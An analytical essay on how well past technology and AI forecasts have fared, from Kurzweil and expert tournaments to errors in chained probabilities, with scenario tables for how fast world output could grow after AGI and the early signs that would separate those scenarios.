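The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many more dated predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), two groups of volunteers scored 172 statements about 2009. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results of a 2020 follow-up on 105 statements about 2019. The volunteers couldn't decide about some of these statements.

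| | 2009, first group | 2009, second group | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | 24% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | 57% | 67% |

Kurzweil counted 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as correct in one tally, and 127 of 147 in another. The volunteers' lower scores aren't necessarily bad, because many of the predictions were specific, and most specific guesses about the future are wrong. The pattern of errors is more informative than the scores. One reader who graded the predictions thought Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software.

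Some of his readers also think his predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. That could mean he is always ten years early, or that the world changes half as fast as he expects. Correcting a seven-month forecast for this would add ten years in the first case but only seven months in the second.

Forecasts of when AI would reach human level have done no better. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, compared 95 of them. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala mainly blame a lack of feedback, since people who predict AI may wait decades to find out whether they were right.

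They also distinguish "grind", meaning progress that mainly takes work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People predict grind fairly well, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. By this standard, estimates of how fast robot factories could multiply deserve more trust than estimates of when someone will make the first molecular assembler.

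Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found few lessons in old forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead. Many were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but didn't define "reliable". Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time has done well if they were 50 percent sure of each, but poorly if they were 90 percent sure.

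The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran some of the best-designed tests of forecasters, but as of 2019 his published results mostly covered forecasts of five years or less. Accuracy fell towards chance over that time, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected.

By these standards, no one can yet score the forecast "a post-human world within a year of AGI". The forecaster would also have to say what counts as AGI, which test of a post-human state applies, and how likely the outcome is.

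### Recent errors in the other direction

Since 2021, forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. That year, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted future scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Their predictions were too low, and a follow-up contest for 2023 had the same result. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI experts underestimated progress even more. Steinhardt's own predictions for 2023 were much closer, so the error isn't inevitable.

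A larger test began in 2022 with 169 participants, some of them experts in a relevant subject and others "superforecasters" with strong records on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse. The experts' errors were not extreme, since they had given the actual results on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY chances of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

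A higher test score doesn't always mean an equal gain in useful ability. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, from 2 to 25 percent within months of the test's release in November 2024. Sarma and colleagues point out that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. They also cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in questions from the MMLU test 57 percent of the time, which suggests it may have seen the test during training.

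These records suggest that correcting every forecast equally for optimism would be a mistake. Forecasters may underestimate the speed of progress in software even when they overestimate it in biology and molecular machinery. The evidence is thin, because most of the examples involving physical technology come from Drexler and Kurzweil, and none of the forecasts concerned a world that already had AGI.

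### Errors in chained forecasts

A forecast with several stages can be wrong even if the estimate for each stage is reasonable. Suppose a fast transition needs four stages to go quickly, and each has an even chance of doing so. Multiplying the chances gives about 6 percent, but this is correct only if the stages are independent. They probably aren't, because a very capable AI would help with all of them.

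Suppose instead that the world is equally likely to be easy or hard to transform. In the easy world, each stage has a 90 percent chance of going quickly, and in the hard world it has a 10 percent chance. Each stage still has an even chance overall, but the chance that all four go quickly is now 33 percent, and so is the chance that all four go slowly. A forecaster who treats linked stages as independent will therefore underestimate both of these chances.

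Multiplying the probabilities of each stage also gives too low an estimate if it ignores other routes to the same result. Suppose molecular manufacturing has a 20 percent chance of transforming industry within ten years, and ordinary robots have an independent 50 percent chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 60 percent. Proof that Drexler's factory could never work would lower the estimate only to 50 percent.

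Some of the fastest forecasts are physical limits used as predictions, which is like planning a journey at a car's top speed. Binder's 16-day doubling time, for example, is a limit based on energy alone. At that pace, eight doublings take about four months. If shortages and breakdowns made growth a third as fast, the same eight doublings would take almost 13 months.

Forecasters also tend to forget that the model itself may be wrong. Roodman's model of economic history gave a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that growth would never explode. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the model is badly wrong, and that an explosion is then as likely as not. The chance of no explosion becomes 5 percent, and the model's tiny figure makes almost no difference. Sarma and colleagues report that single teams or individuals usually build the influential models of AI progress, and that outsiders have not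 systematically tried to reproduce the results or find coding errors.

A forecast can also affect what it predicts. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, called his law of chip progress more or less self-fulfilling, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. A widely believed forecast of a fast takeoff could attract investment and speed up the transition, or alarm governments into delaying it.

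### Adding up the stages

The table gives four illustrative cases. Each adds up the time taken by the stages from AGI until world output has doubled eight times, a 256-fold increase. The doubling times in Cases A and B are based loosely on Binder's, and the other inputs are assumptions.

| Case | Before growth speeds up | Time for each doubling | 2-fold output | 16-fold output | 256-fold output |
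|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 month for software, 2 for molecular manufacturing | 16 days | 3.5 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| B | 1 year for software | 4 years, then 1 year, halving after every three | 5 years | 8 years | 9.75 years |
| C | 5 years for software, 15 for adoption | 2 years | 22 years | 28 years | 36 years |
| D | No full automation | 23 years, from growth of 3% a year | 23 years | 92 years | 185 years |

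In Case B, the first doubling takes four years. The next three take a year each, the three after that take six months each, and the last takes three months.

If energy use rose in proportion, a 256-fold increase would bring it to about 4,600 terawatts, and Binder's solar panels would have to cover about three-quarters of Earth's land. Machines might do most of the world's thinking long before then, so the 2-fold and 16-fold columns may be more relevant to the first test of a post-human state.

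The sums leave out ordinary growth during the early stages. In Case C, twenty years of growth at 3 percent would provide most of one doubling and reduce the total to about 34 years.

Case A has a more serious gap. Its two months for molecular manufacturing have to cover all the laboratory work and the growth of the new industry from one microscopic machine to roughly the size of today's industry. Growing from one kilogram of machinery to a billion tonnes takes about 40 doublings. At one doubling a day, that takes about six weeks, which leaves very little time for the laboratory work. At 16 days per doubling, it takes 21 months.

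### Which inputs matter most

The next table halves or doubles one input at a time.

| Case and total | Input changed | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 7.2 months | Software | 6.7 months | 8.2 months |
| | Molecular manufacturing | 6.2 months | 9.2 months |
| | Doubling time | 5.1 months | 11.4 months |
| B: 9.75 years | Software | 9.25 years | 10.75 years |
| | First doubling | 7.75 years | 13.75 years |
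| | Later doubling times | 7.4 years | 14.5 years |
| C: 36 years | Software | 33.5 years | 41 years |
| | Adoption | 28.5 years | 51 years |
| | Doubling time | 28 years | 52 years |
| D: 185 years | Growth rate | 370 years | 92 years |

In the first three cases, the total depends most on doubling times and least on software. But some inputs could be wrong by far more than a factor of two. If molecular manufacturing needed 65 successive rounds of laboratory work at two weeks each, Case A would take almost three years, and with 200 rounds it would take just over eight. If molecular manufacturing never worked and growth followed Case B, the total would be 8.8 years, even if superintelligence arrived after one month.

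Case B depends more on the slow first doubling than on whether growth keeps accelerating. If every doubling after the first took a full year, the total would rise only from 9.75 to 12 years. In Case C, the 15 years for adoption are probably the least certain input. Cutting them to five would reduce the total to 26 years.

Changing one input at a time treats the stages as independent, so the table probably understates the importance of software. Suppose that in Case B superintelligence arrived after one month and then halved every doubling time by designing better factories. The total would fall to about 4.5 years, compared with 8.8 years if only the software stage were shorter.

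None of the four cases includes changing human beings. A six-year trial of a treatment for ageing would last ten times as long as Case A. Even if Case A's extreme assumptions were right, the result after seven months would be a vast machine economy in which people still had much the same bodies and lifespans.

### Early signs

Sarma and colleagues suggest two developments that should make people reconsider forecasts that AGI is far off: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and automation of more than half of AI research. Both are also relevant to the speed of takeoff, but the second can be misleading because, as ideas get harder to find, companies may need more automation just to maintain the present pace of progress.

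A better sign of Case A's software stage would be that each round of improvement took less time than the last while the number of chips stayed the same. Case A also needs results from chemistry. Most new molecular designs would have to work on the first or second attempt, and someone would have to build a molecular device that can make working parts for another like itself. Without these results, even very fast progress in software would fit Case B just as well.

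Case B should be visible in ordinary industrial statistics. Orders for machine tools, robots and electrical equipment would rise first, and machinery would make up a growing share of output. The electricity supply would have to grow by about 19 percent a year to double in four years. Robot crews that finished factories in months would be another good sign, especially if companies could do this in many places.

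In Case C, AI would do well in trials, but organisations would be slow to rely on it. Companies would run pilot projects for years, and hospitals and power companies would still require a person to approve each important decision. This delay wouldn't show up in surveys that only count the firms using AI, so a better measure would be the share of working hours or decisions that firms had handed over to it.

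In case D, AI and robots would keep failing at some essential tasks for years, despite many attempts and much more computing power. Pay for those tasks would probably rise, because the rest of the economy couldn't expand without the people who did them.

Growth figures would not distinguish Case C from Case D for about twenty years, since both economies would grow at about 3 percent a year until adoption was complete. The number of essential tasks that only people could do would be a better guide, because it would keep falling in Case C, even while firms were slow to adopt the technology, and would stop falling in Case D.
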